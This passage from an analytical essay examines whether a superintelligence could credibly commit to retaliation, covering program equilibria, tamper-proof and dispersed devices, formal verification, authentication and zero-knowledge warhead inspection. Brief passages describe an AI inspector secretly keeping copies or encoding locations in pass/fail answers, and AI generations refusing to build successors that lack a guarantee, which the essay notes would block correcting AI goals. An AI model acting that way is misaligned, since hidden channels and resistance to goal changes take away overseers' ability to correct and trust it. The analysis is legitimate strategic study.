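In another, worse equilibrium, A's program attacks regardless of B's program, and B's program never retaliates. A gets 10 and B gets −100. B would not gain by switching to retaliation, because A would still attack and B would get −101. The outcome may therefore depend on who binds itself first, which could lead to a commitment race. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) describes the more general result that program equilibria can produce any individually rational outcome, meaning one in which each player gets at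 least what it could secure for itself. These outcomes include very unequal bargains.

A program's default when it is unsure also matters. DupocBot defects if it cannot find a proof. A weapons program with the same design would attack any rival it failed to understand, whereas B's program does nothing unless there is an attack.

The threat works only if A can read B's code. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, because outsiders can often query an AI model without seeing its internal workings. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs cooperated more when given more information about each other.

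B's program also has to run, and a first strike might destroy B's computer before the program acts. Theorists usually assume that every program finishes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assigns a default action, such as defecting, to any program that does not. But no player in these games can destroy the other's computer.

Finally, neither side can have a hidden second program. If A suspects that B has another program that can cancel the retaliation, A may not believe the threat. A might also show B a peaceful program while a hidden one prepares an attack. The model rules out both problems by giving each player only one program, but real rivals could own any number of computers.

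*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* gives smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain such as Ethereum, as an example of programs that can inspect each other. But Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that using such mutual transparency to build trust had yet to find practical applications.

### Why build a separate machine?

Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents could themselves serve as commitment devices. A superintelligence might still want a separate machine, because an attack could destroy the superintelligence before it carried out its threat. A machine in another location might survive, but so might a copy of the superintelligence.

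An attacker could also break into the superintelligence's hardware and change its goals. An agent that can rewrite itself may be especially vulnerable, because an attacker could use the same tools. A machine with a permanently fixed rule would avoid this problem, if anyone could build one.

Or the attacker might negotiate with the superintelligence to avoid retaliation, which it could not do with a simple machine. After the attack, A has 10 and would fall to −100 if B retaliated, while B would gain nothing by retaliating. Suppose A offers to give back 4 if B does not retaliate. B would then have −96, instead of the −101 it would have after retaliating, and A would keep 6. Both prefer the deal to retaliation, and if A expects B to accept, it gains by attacking. B might refuse because it does not trust A to keep its word, but two superintelligences might find a way to guarantee the transfer.

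A small machine may also be easier to inspect than a mind. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the difficulty of interpreting AI systems makes war between humans and AI more likely, because each side may misjudge the other's strength. Similarly, even with a complete copy of a superintelligence, a rival might not know how it would behave after a devastating attack. The rival could simulate an attack, but the copy might recognise the test. A rule that fires when certain sensors detect certain events could be short enough to analyse completely.

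The rival has to be able to check the rule and also know that the superintelligence cannot override it. Hammond and colleagues argue that people have a reason to hand some commitments over to AI, because those commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene. A superintelligence might similarly have to hand its commitment over to something much less intelligent.

### The case for keeping judgement

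A capable agent can notice things that the designers of a fixed rule did not foresee, such as a faulty sensor or an attack by someone else. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. The power to intervene therefore helps only if someone uses it well. A superintelligence could examine far more evidence in a minute than those operators could.

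Hammond and colleagues recommend research on AI systems that can renegotiate their commitments when circumstances change. This ability would make many ordinary agreements safer, but it is a problem for deterrence, because a devastating attack is itself a change of circumstances, after which the attacker would want to renegotiate.

Lewis thought leaders could keep their judgement without weakening deterrence. In a real nuclear war, they would not know how much of their country had survived, how many weapons the enemy had left or whether a counterattack might stop the war. They might reasonably decide to strike the enemy's remaining weapons, and Lewis thought this prospect was frightening enough to deter anyone. He therefore considered a commitment to pointless revenge an unnecessary danger. He called the paradox "completely bogus" as a description of American nuclear deterrence.

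This argument depends on ignorance, so it may not apply to a superintelligence. An agent that is better at recognising a mistaken retaliation may also be better at recognising a pointless one. With good sensors and accurate predictions, a superintelligence might know that retaliating would achieve nothing, and its rival might know that it knew. Kavka's paradox could then be a more realistic problem for superintelligences than it was for Cold War leaders.

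A compromise would let the superintelligence judge whether an attack has happened but not whether retaliating is worthwhile. Gauthier similarly accepted that people may reasonably change their minds about a promise if they were wrong about the situation. But an agent that does not want to retaliate has a motive to decide that no attack took place, or that somebody else was responsible.

### When the device is about to fire

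Suppose a superintelligence protects a population and has built a device that would kill everyone if it detected an attack. A rival attacks anyway and kills 90% of the population. The trigger has correctly detected the attack, and the device will fire in one minute. Firing would destroy everything the superintelligence still values.

The agent's ability to recognise mistakes does not help here, because there has been no mistake. If it can stop the device, it has every reason to do so. Lewis and Gauthier, in his 1994 work, would both tell it to. Under Gauthier's 1984 theory, the agent should let the device fire if building the device was a good gamble. An agent that had followed MacIntosh's advice might also let the device fire, but it would have come to value retaliation, so it would not see the result as the loss of everything it values.

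A rival that expected the superintelligence to stop the device would have little reason to fear it. The next table uses illustrative figures to show the losses that could result. It counts the death of the whole population as a loss of 100 and the rival's attack alone as a loss of 90, and it assumes that the superintelligence would catch three out of four false triggers.

| Arrangement | Chance of attack | Chance of an unstopped false trigger | Expected loss |
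|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 10% | 0% | 9 |
| A device that nobody can stop | 1% | 2% | 3 |
| A device that the superintelligence can stop for any reason | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 |
| A device that it can stop only if there has been no attack | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5 |

With these figures, the superintelligence is right to build a device that nobody can stop, even though it would be right to stop the device if it could. This is Kavka's paradox with a machine in place of the intention. A device that the superintelligence can stop for any reason is slightly worse than no device, because it does not deter the rival and might still fire by mistake. The unstoppable device is also worse than none if its chance of a false trigger is above 8%.

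The last arrangement has the lowest expected loss, but only if the rival believes the superintelligence would never use the override to stop a genuine retaliation. That is hard to believe when only the override could save the survivors.

If the device harmed only the attacker, the surviving tenth of the population might live, and the superintelligence would have much less reason to stop it. Building a device that kills everyone makes sense only if nothing less destructive would deter the rival. Such a device would have to withstand its builder as well as the enemy, and the builder knows how it works and may have a minute to disable it.

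## Whether retaliation can be made tamper-proof and dispersed

A retaliatory device has to resist interference for as long as it is in service. A minute is very little time to break into a well-guarded machine, but its builder has years beforehand to leave itself a way in, and its enemies can spend those years looking for one.

### Who might tamper with the device

A device is tamper-proof against a party if that party can affect whether it fires only by choosing whether to carry out the attack it is built to retaliate against. No real machine fully meets this standard, and engineers can only make tampering slower and more expensive.

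The rival will try to keep the device from firing so that it can attack without retaliation. A third country might want to set the device off because it would profit if two stronger countries destroyed each other, and a blackmailer might threaten to set it off. The owner may want to stop the device after an attack, like the superintelligence that would rather save the surviving tenth of its population. It may also want an excuse to strike first. Patell and Guest point out that even if weapons are built to fire only in response to aggression, an operator could use them for a first strike by making them register an attack that hasn't happened.

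A retaliation system is hardest to protect from its own owner, and existing technology mostly guards against other people. Many nuclear weapons have locks, called permissive action links, that stop anyone from firing them without authorisation, but a government that holds the codes can always use them. Patell and Guest take these locks as evidence that a state can credibly lock a weapon, though they add that the locks restrain individuals and not the military as a whole.

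An owner that wanted to bind itself would have to destroy every copy of the codes or put the device where the owner could not reach it in time. Even then, it might get around the commitment, for example by building interceptors to shoot down its own retaliatory missiles. Patell and Guest see a similar loophole in promises not to attack, since a state could lock its existing weapons and then build replacements without locks.

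Leaving the owner an override also weakens the protection against everyone else. A rival that has taken over the owner's computers, or is holding the owner's leaders at gunpoint, can use whatever powers the owner kept.

The designer also has to choose what happens when the device detects tampering. If it shuts down, the rival can disarm it by tampering with it. If it fires, as the machine in *Dr. Strangelove* does when anyone tries to disarm it, a saboteur or a clumsy repair could set it off. It could instead raise an alarm and wait for guards, which is much safer in peacetime but doesn't work if the guards are dead.

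### From sensing to firing

To retaliate, a device has to detect the attack, determine that the conditions for retaliation are met, send an order and fire its payload. Any of these steps can fail to happen when it should, or happen when it should not.

| Link | Failing to act | Acting wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The attack destroys the sensors, or takes a form they cannot register | An accident, a natural event or a deliberate fake looks like an attack |
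| Deciding | Someone has altered the program, or the rule does not cover this kind of attack | A coding error or a badly chosen rule treats something harmless as an attack |
| Communicating | Jamming or physical damage stops the order | Someone forges an order |
| Firing | The weapons are destroyed, worn out or intercepted | A fault sets off a weapon without any order |

Retaliation needs all four links to work. If each works 95% of the time after an attack, and they fail independently, the whole chain works only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). For the chain to reach 95%, each link would have to be almost 99% reliable. This calculation is optimistic, because an intelligent enemy would concentrate its effort on the weakest link.

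A wrongful firing is easier to cause, because one bad link can be enough. If a sensor reports an attack that never happened, the device will fire even if every other link works perfectly.

### Faking an attack and hiding a real one

A rival planning a first strike would want to hide it from the device, while someone who wants the device to fire would have to fake an attack. The rival might also fake attacks to discredit the device, since after enough false alarms the owner might demand stronger evidence before firing or switch the device off.

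Patell and Guest compare how hard it is to hide an event with how hard it is to fake one. Faking is often harder because it may require a message that passes as genuine, while hiding may only require jamming a signal. But they expect hiding to be harder when sensors monitor the physical world, as radar and seismic instruments do. A rival faking an attack can choose the time and place and needs to produce only enough of the right traces, whereas one hiding a large attack has to suppress every trace the sensors could pick up.

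The comparison also depends on what the device does when it hears nothing. In a fail-deadly device, silence counts towards firing, and this changes what each kind of deceiver has to do:

| | Silence does not count as evidence | Silence counts towards firing |
|---|---|---|
| To hide a real attack | Jam the sensor reports | Forge the signal that all is well |
| To fake an attack | Forge a sensor report | Jam the signal that all is well |

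Since jamming is usually easier than forging, a fail-deadly device is harder to silence but easier to set off. Perimeter requires both nuclear explosions and silence from the leadership, which makes it harder to trigger with a fake attack. But this also gives an attacker another way to prevent retaliation, because they could leave the line intact and imitate the leaders on it. Requiring any additional kind of evidence similarly makes false triggers harder and blocking retaliation easier.

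An automated weapon is less likely to make a mistake if the question it has to answer is simple. Patell and Guest contrast a weapon that only has to determine its location, so that it can disable itself over foreign territory, with one that has to judge whether a first strike has taken place. Counting nuclear explosions is relatively simple. Recognising an unfamiliar attack by drones or hackers probably requires something like a machine-learning model, and an adversary can mislead today's models with carefully altered inputs. A rival with a copy of the model could privately test millions of such inputs before risking a real attack. Patell and Guest warn that this weakness could persist even as AI systems become much more capable in general.

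If two rivals tried to agree on which signs should count as evidence of an attack, each would have a reason to argue for signs it secretly knew how to fake or hide.

### A hundred hidden units

A device in one place gives the rival a single target. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner instead hides 100 units, each with its own sensors, computer and payload, and that a first strike disables each one with probability 0.95. The strike disables 95 units on average, but if the units fail independently, the chance that it disables all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

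Units that share a design may share a flaw, such as a compromised chip or a faint radio emission that reveals every unit's location. If there is a 10% chance that the rival has found a flaw that lets it disable all the units at once, the chance that at least one survives falls from 99.4% to about 89% (0.9 × 0.994). Even a million units could not raise that chance above 90%.

Adding a second design helps more than adding units of the same design. With two designs, 50 units of each, and an independent 10% chance of a fatal flaw in each design, at least one unit survives about 97% of the time. The flaws might not be independent, though, because the same superintelligence would probably have designed both kinds, with the same blind spots, and might have bought parts for both from the same factories.

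More units also mean more chances of a false trigger. Suppose that each unit misfires once in 10,000 years on average. If any unit can fire alone, the chance of at least one misfire among 100 units is about 1% a year. The owner could require two units to agree before either fires. There are 4,950 possible pairs, and the chance that both members of a given pair misfire in the same year is one in 100 million, so the yearly risk falls to about 0.005%. But then at least two units have to survive the first strike to retaliate.

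| Units that have to agree | Chance that enough survive | The same, with a 10% chance of a shared flaw | Chance of a false trigger each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 89% | 1% |
| 2 | 96% | 87% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 88% | 79% | 0.00002% |

Requiring two units instead of one seems worthwhile, since it makes a false trigger about 200 times less likely and lowers survival by only about three percentage points. It also stops an outsider who captures a single unit from firing it. Requiring a third unit lowers survival by considerably more.

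The trade-off is worse than the table suggests. Units that must agree before firing have to communicate while the rival is trying to jam them, a weakness that units able to fire alone don't have. The last column also assumes that units misfire independently. If something such as a bad software update fools all of them at once every thousand years on average, the yearly risk of a misfire cannot fall below 0.1%, however many units have to agree.

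Dispersal also multiplies the total payload. If any single surviving unit must be able to do enough harm to deter the rival, all 100 together can do 100 times that much. A first strike would leave only about five units to retaliate, but a false trigger in peacetime could fire all 100 and do about twenty times as much damage. An owner that relies on numbers to ensure that an ordinary deterrent survives a first strike could end up with something close to a doomsday machine.

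Hidden units also fail to bind an owner that knows where they are, because it could send each of them a cancellation or destroy them. Units that moved at random without reporting their positions would be much harder for the owner to stop, but they would also be harder to maintain, and harder to recover if the owner wanted to disarm in peacetime.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

AI has recently improved the prospects for the program that decides whether to fire more than for any other link. Engineers usually test a program by running it on many examples, which can miss the one case that matters. In formal verification, someone instead proves mathematically that the program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, and a computer checks each step of the proof.

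Formal verification used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which its model Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. Claude worked on the compiled code, the instructions the processor runs, and found bugs that people had missed for years. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, also down to machine instructions. Proofs now also cover the compiled core of xv6, a small teaching operating system, running on eight processors at once and through power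 cuts.

Nobody could read proofs of this length, but a proof checker can verify them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it. The checker is a fairly small program that people can examine closely.

A retaliation program with a simple rule would be easy to verify by comparison. A proof could show, for example, that it never sends a firing order unless at least five sensors have reported explosions, whatever its other inputs. That would rule out the coding errors Herman Kahn worried about. If the proof also showed that nobody could cancel retaliation through the program, it would rule out a hidden instruction for doing so.

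The proof would cover only the properties and conditions specified in it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs for the 123 libraries cover 239 specified points where test data enters the code, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a processor running Linux. They show that the programs will finish without crashing or failing certain internal checks, but a program that does so can still give the wrong answer.

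Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He says a machine can check the proofs, but people still have to trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker. He is optimistic about the method, but notes that even seL4 and the compiler CompCert, which experts examined for years, turned out to have bugs.

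Many such bugs lie just outside the part that was proved correct. When researchers tested CompCert with random programs, they found no errors in the verified optimising stages but did find some in an earlier, unverified stage. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells formally verified software. Cryspen accused the finders of bad faith and published a long post about what the method can and cannot do. In another case, a tester found a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, a language for writing proofs. Every verified program that ran on this software depended on the faulty part. In a dispersed device, a flaw like this would be present in all 100 units, even if each had a correct proof.

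For a retaliatory device, the most important gaps are physical. A proof about a model of a chip does not cover a chip that a supplier has secretly altered or that radiation has damaged. A proof about sensor reports cannot show that the reports are true. A saboteur can cause a false reading without breaking the program by placing a source of heat and light in front of a sensor. The program will then handle that reading exactly as it was proven to.

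A proof also cannot show that the rule was a good one. A modern proof could establish that Kahn's computer would follow its five-explosion rule exactly. The owner could still destroy the wrong country, because whether five explosions always mean a Soviet attack depends on facts outside the program.

### Messages that a rival cannot forge

When the sensors, computers and weapons are in different places, each has to check that a message comes from the others. The usual tool is a digital signature, a number that the sender computes from the message with a secret key and that anyone can check with a matching public key. In RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who could quickly find the two primes could work out the secret key and sign false orders.

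Nobody has proved that forging signatures is hard for any digital signature scheme. Such a proof would settle the question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Cryptographers trust their schemes because many clever people have tried to break them and failed. Those failures are reasonable evidence that human attackers will keep failing, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would fail.

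AI has already made some attacks on cryptography cheaper. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that agents working with cryptographers cut the cost of forging signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys, an old size, and found a cheaper way to factor the keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

By the end of November 2026, there were rumours that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA encryption. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's information security agency was reviewing the claims. Anonymous sources had also told Reuters that Anthropic planned an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The evidence for a break was thin. *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (America 2.0, 2026), which tracks the claim, had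 found no published method or demonstration by 29 November. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who trusted some of the rumours, wrote that the breakthrough he knew about would not put any system now in use in imminent danger.

A retaliatory device might have to stay secure for decades, and a rival that learned to forge the signatures on its messages would have a strong reason to keep that secret. The owner would keep trusting the signatures until the rival used forged ones to cancel retaliation at every site.

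There is an older method that does not depend on any unproven assumption. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a large prime number *p* and on two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and *p* − 1. To send a message *m*, which is also a number in that range, the sender attaches a tag:

t = am + b (mod p)

Here "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. The receiver repeats the calculation and accepts the message if the tags match. A forger who intercepts *m* and *t* has one equation with two unknowns, so *p* different pairs of *a* and *b* remain possible, all equally likely. Each pair gives a different tag for any given false message. The forger can therefore only guess, and succeeds with probability 1/*p*, however powerful its computers are. If *p* is about 2¹²⁸, the probability is roughly 3 in 10³⁹.

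Each pair of secret numbers can authenticate only one message, but storing enough pairs is easy. A signal that all is well, sent every hour for 50 years, would use about 440,000 pairs, which fit into 14 megabytes. Keeping them secret is harder. Anyone with a copy of the list can forge messages perfectly, including the owner. To bind itself, the owner would have to destroy its own copy of any numbers that could cancel retaliation. The method also doesn't protect against jamming, because a message that never arrives has no tag to check.

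### Devices that grow old

A device that resists tampering when it enters service may not resist it ten years later, because the rival can keep studying it with better sensors and more computing power each year. The protection from dispersal is very sensitive to such improvements. In the example of 100 units, raising the chance that a first strike disables each one from 95% to 99% cuts the chance that any survive from 99.4% to 63%. At 99.9%, the chance that any survive is less than 10%. The owner might see these as small improvements in the rival's technology, or might not notice them.

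The decline could be fast. pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI could gain the ability to carry out a disarming strike within two to five years, because it could answer each of the defender's countermeasures faster than the defender could produce new ones. The estimate assumes AI workers that automate most engineering but are not necessarily superintelligent. A retaliation device that cannot be changed would do worse than a slow defender, because it could not adopt any new countermeasures.

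Updating the device is a possible remedy, but any means of updating it can also be used to tamper with it. The rival might steal the owner's keys and send a false update, or an outsider might bribe an engineer. The owner itself could also remove retaliation from the program.

Delaying changes would solve part of this problem. Suppose no change takes effect until 30 days after the owner submits it. The owner could still correct mistakes or retire the device, but could not back out in the minute after an attack. A rival that slipped in a false update would have to keep it hidden for a month before striking. But a dangerous fault would also stay in place for a month after the owner discovered it.

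Replacing the whole device avoids updates, but the replacement may not be as binding as the original. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem. One solution they consider is for each generation of AI systems to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve. It would also be risky, because people may need to change an AI system's goals to correct dangerous mistakes, and this arrangement would deliberately prevent that.

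### Preserving a goal for a very long time

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to run institutions that competently pursued them, for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Human institutions change because their members die and their successors want different things. An AI system could store its goals as digital data, correct any errors, and keep copies in many places so that no local disaster would destroy them all.

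Error correction can preserve a stored rule for a very long time. Suppose a rule takes up a million bits, each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year, and the system compares its copies once a year and resets any bit that differs between them to the majority value. With one copy, the rule would pick up an error about once a year. With three copies, an error would get through only if the same bit flipped in two of them in the same year, about once in 330,000 years. With five copies, an error would get through about once in 100 billion years.

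Preserving the data is enough only if learning cannot change the system's goals. If it can, something must also check that the goals have stayed the same, perhaps by comparing the system with an untouched earlier copy. A fixed retaliation rule avoids this problem because the device does not learn, but a rival will eventually work out how to defeat such a device. A superintelligence that keeps learning could keep improving its defences, at some risk that its commitment to retaliate would change.

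Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also allowed that a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could still disrupt such an institution. Their case for the longest periods assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and have given it the means to defend itself. A retaliatory device, by contrast, has to work during a devastating attack by an opponent that may be as intelligent as its owner. Its weapons and sensors would probably become useless long before its stored rule decayed. If the rivalry ended peacefully, the rule could keep the device armed long after there was no one left to deter.

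## Proving to a rival that the device exists and works

Even a device that can resist tampering for decades deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. The Soviet Union gave up this deterrent effect when it kept Perimeter secret. But whatever the owner reveals to make the device believable may also help the rival disable it. For example, a rival can count missile silos in satellite pictures, so it doesn't doubt that they exist, but it can also use the pictures to target them.

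The United States and the Soviet Union met this problem in 1963, when they discussed banning all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so on-site inspections would reassure both sides but also give each a chance to spy. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

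A device can become less effective once a rival knows it exists. pimpale calls doomsday weapons "a wasting asset" because a country that knows about them can prepare, for instance by planning how to live with heavy fallout. The owner then has to make the weapon more powerful to keep the same effect.

Proving that a retaliatory device exists is in one respect easier than verifying an arms limit. Inspectors enforcing a limit have to worry about extra weapons hidden elsewhere. A rival deciding whether to attack only needs to know that the owner has enough weapons to retaliate, and any extras make attacking even less attractive.

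| What the rival has to believe | How the owner could show it | What this might give away |
|---|---|---|
| The device exists | Let the rival inspect units chosen at random | Some locations |
| It works | Test units while the rival watches | How the weapons perform and where they are weak |
| Its rule is as stated | Publish the program and let the rival check that the units run it | Which attacks would not set it off |
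| Nobody can switch it off | Let the rival examine every part and connection | Almost everything needed to disable it |

### Tests and random inspections

A public test can show that a weapon fires, but the owner chooses which one to test and can prepare it carefully. Nobody can test a payload meant to kill everyone. The trigger is also hard to test without a real attack. The owner could feed it simulated sensor readings, but the input used for the test could also be used to feed it false readings.

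If the rival chooses which units to inspect, the owner can't show it only the working ones. Suppose the owner claims to have 100 hidden units, but 20 are empty shells. If the rival inspects ten at random, it has about a 90% chance of finding at least one shell. If 50 are shells, that chance rises to more than 99.9%.

The rival has to choose units without learning where the others are. Missile submarines offer a rough version of this, since satellites can count them in port but cannot easily follow them at sea. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describe a more exact method based on a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. A computer turns a secret entry and a random number into a short code. The code hides the entry, but the owner cannot later produce a different entry that fits it. For hidden units, an inspection could work like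 this:

1. The owner gives the rival 100 codes, one for each unit's location.
2. The rival picks ten codes at random.
3. The owner reveals the ten locations, and the rival checks them against the codes.
4. Inspectors visit those ten sites and learn nothing directly about the other 90.
5. The owner moves the ten units to new hiding places and issues new codes.

Perry and Zhukov's system tracks warheads under a treaty. It links all the codes for each warhead into a chain so that a country can't rewrite the warhead's history, and it proves that each update follows the treaty's rules without revealing the update. As Lawfare describes the general technique, one side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can verify that the program ran correctly.

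These methods cannot show that the original data were true. Perry and Zhukov reply that countries keep accurate records of their warheads for their own safety, and that keeping a second, false set would risk losing track of real weapons. This is less reassuring when the owner may be bluffing, because it risks little by keeping false records about empty shells. Only the visits can expose the bluff, and they must happen soon after the sites are chosen. Otherwise, an owner with just ten real units could move those units to the ten chosen sites.

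Repeated inspections also leak information. A superintelligence might work out from ten revealed sites how the owner chose the other 90. Daley warns that a monitored country has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future AI systems, as well as what the rival can infer today.

### Zero-knowledge inspection of warheads

Inspectors who visit one unit may discover a flaw that all the others share. Ideally, they would learn only that the unit is genuine. Arms controllers want the same kind of inspection when a country offers a warhead for dismantling, because the warhead's design is secret.

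A common proposal for verifying nuclear warheads is an information barrier, a machine that measures the warhead in detail but shows only a green or red light. The owner has to be sure that the machine leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that the light shows the true result. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a method that never records the secret information. It adapts a cryptographic idea, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

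An earlier paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to convince Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a different large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they are equal, he can be fairly confident that the bags matched. He learns almost nothing about the number in each bag, because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

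For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles and detectors take the place of buckets:

1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead that they have reason to trust, such as one from a missile on active duty.
2. The owner privately preloads sets of detectors with the "negative" of the image that a genuine warhead would produce.
3. The inspectors decide at random which set to use with the reference warhead and which with the item under test.
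4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and adds to the counts in the detectors behind it.
5. Both sides read the totals.

Suppose the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,000 counts per detector, and a genuine warhead would add 300 at one of them. The owner preloads that detector with 700. A genuine warhead then brings it to about 1,000, like every other detector, so the inspectors see a blank picture. A fake that adds 450 counts brings it to 1,150. Random variation is only about 32 counts (the square root of 1,000), so the excess of 150 stands out.

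An owner could try to cheat by preloading one set of detectors with 550 to match the fake, but this works only if the inspectors happen to pair that set with the fake. With two objects, the chance of that is 50%, and the chance of it happening five times in a row is about 3%. Glaser (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on blocks of aluminium and steel instead of warheads. Their detectors held tiny droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons struck, so there were no electronics to tamper with. The researchers could confirm a matching arrangement and detect significantly different ones. They also calculated that with ten objects, and a 10% chance of missing a mismatch, a cheating owner would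 escape detection at most 19% of the time. A cheating owner also risks revealing part of the secret image, because a mismatch leaves it visible.

Researchers have since tried to make the measuring equipment easier to trust. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a neutron counter from about 500 ordinary electrical components, each large enough to X-ray or test separately. A modern chip may have millions of parts, and no current inspection can rule out hidden functions among them. The detector's raw signal passes through only 15 of the components, and inspectors see only counts from two agreed time windows. A foil of undisclosed thickness disguises what those counts would otherwise reveal. In a demonstration, the system distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge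 that someone could still swap a component at the factory or in transit, and that they have not yet worked out how to check the detector, power supply and cables.

These methods could show that a retaliatory device's payload is genuine, but a neutron image doesn't show when the device will fire. Kowitt and colleagues' approach might help with that too, because a trigger made of a few hundred large parts would be much easier to show a rival than one that runs on a modern computer. Such a simple trigger could probably follow only a simple rule, such as counting explosions, so it would miss unfamiliar kinds of attack.

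### Inspectors that forget

pimpale suggests using AI systems as inspectors, because someone can wipe their memories afterwards. They could examine extremely sensitive details and report only whether they had found a problem. At first they would probably need help from human inspectors, whom the inspected country would supervise closely to stop leaks.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) treats forgetting as a kind of commitment. In one example, two countries on the brink of war send generals to inspect each other's bases. The generals compare the forces, negotiate a settlement based on who would win, and then forget what they saw. If they could remember, each country would hide its secret weapons, because the other could break off the talks and use what it had learned.

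It is difficult to prove that an AI inspector has forgotten what it saw because, as Schlegel and Sun note, it could keep a hidden copy. They propose running it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that outsiders cannot read and that can prove which program it is running. But researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by studying its timing and memory use. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar scheme in which AI agents judge an invention without handing it to the buyer. According to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), that scheme splits the encryption across hardware from several suppliers, so that breaking into one supplier's hardware does not reveal the secret.

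Two hostile superpowers may not agree on who should supply the inspector's computer. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an online essay, reports that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, even after decades of arms-control talks. If the owner supplies the computer, the rival may suspect that it has been rigged to give a false result. If the rival supplies it, the owner may fear that it contains a hidden transmitter. Destroying the computer after each visit would remove any copies stored on it but would not stop it from sending signals during the visit.

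Even a one-word inspection result can leak information. A dishonest inspector could use "pass" and "fail" to encode a unit's location instead of its condition, and thirty-six such answers are enough to identify a square 100 metres across anywhere on Earth. The owner could limit this by moving the unit between inspections, but it cannot prevent an honest "fail" from revealing to the rival that this may be a good time to attack.

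### Why a missing off switch is so hard to prove

The owner can prove that a device has a trigger by showing it to the rival. Proving that the device has no secret off switch is harder, because the owner has to rule out every form it could take, including a radio receiver, a line of code, an altered chip and a copy of a cancellation key in somebody's safe.

A partial search can still be useful. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the device has a hidden switch, and that a search would find an existing switch 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the rival should lower its estimate to about 17% (0.1 ÷ 0.6). The earlier formula gives the threshold for how big a prize would justify an attack. If the device is 90% likely to survive and the owner would certainly use any switch it had, a search that finds nothing raises that threshold from 84 to 304. Certainty that there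 was no switch would raise it to 910.

Claims about AI systems raise the same difficulty. According to Patell and Guest, a rival would trust a promise not to build threatening AI only if it knew that the AI systems it can inspect are harmless, that nobody has altered them since the inspection, and that there are no others in secret data centres. The owner of a retaliatory device likewise has to show that the device has no internal off switch and that nothing outside could stop it.

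In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues list the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main challenges in checking agreements about AI. They think a few years of serious work could make it possible to verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years of this work, partly because militaries are secretive about them. Even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models directly, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so a trigger that used an advanced AI model to recognise attacks would be especially hard to check.

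Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They argue that physical access, such as inspecting data centres, can often substitute for ideal technical tools, many of which do not exist yet. But the owner of a hidden device can offer very little physical access without exposing it.

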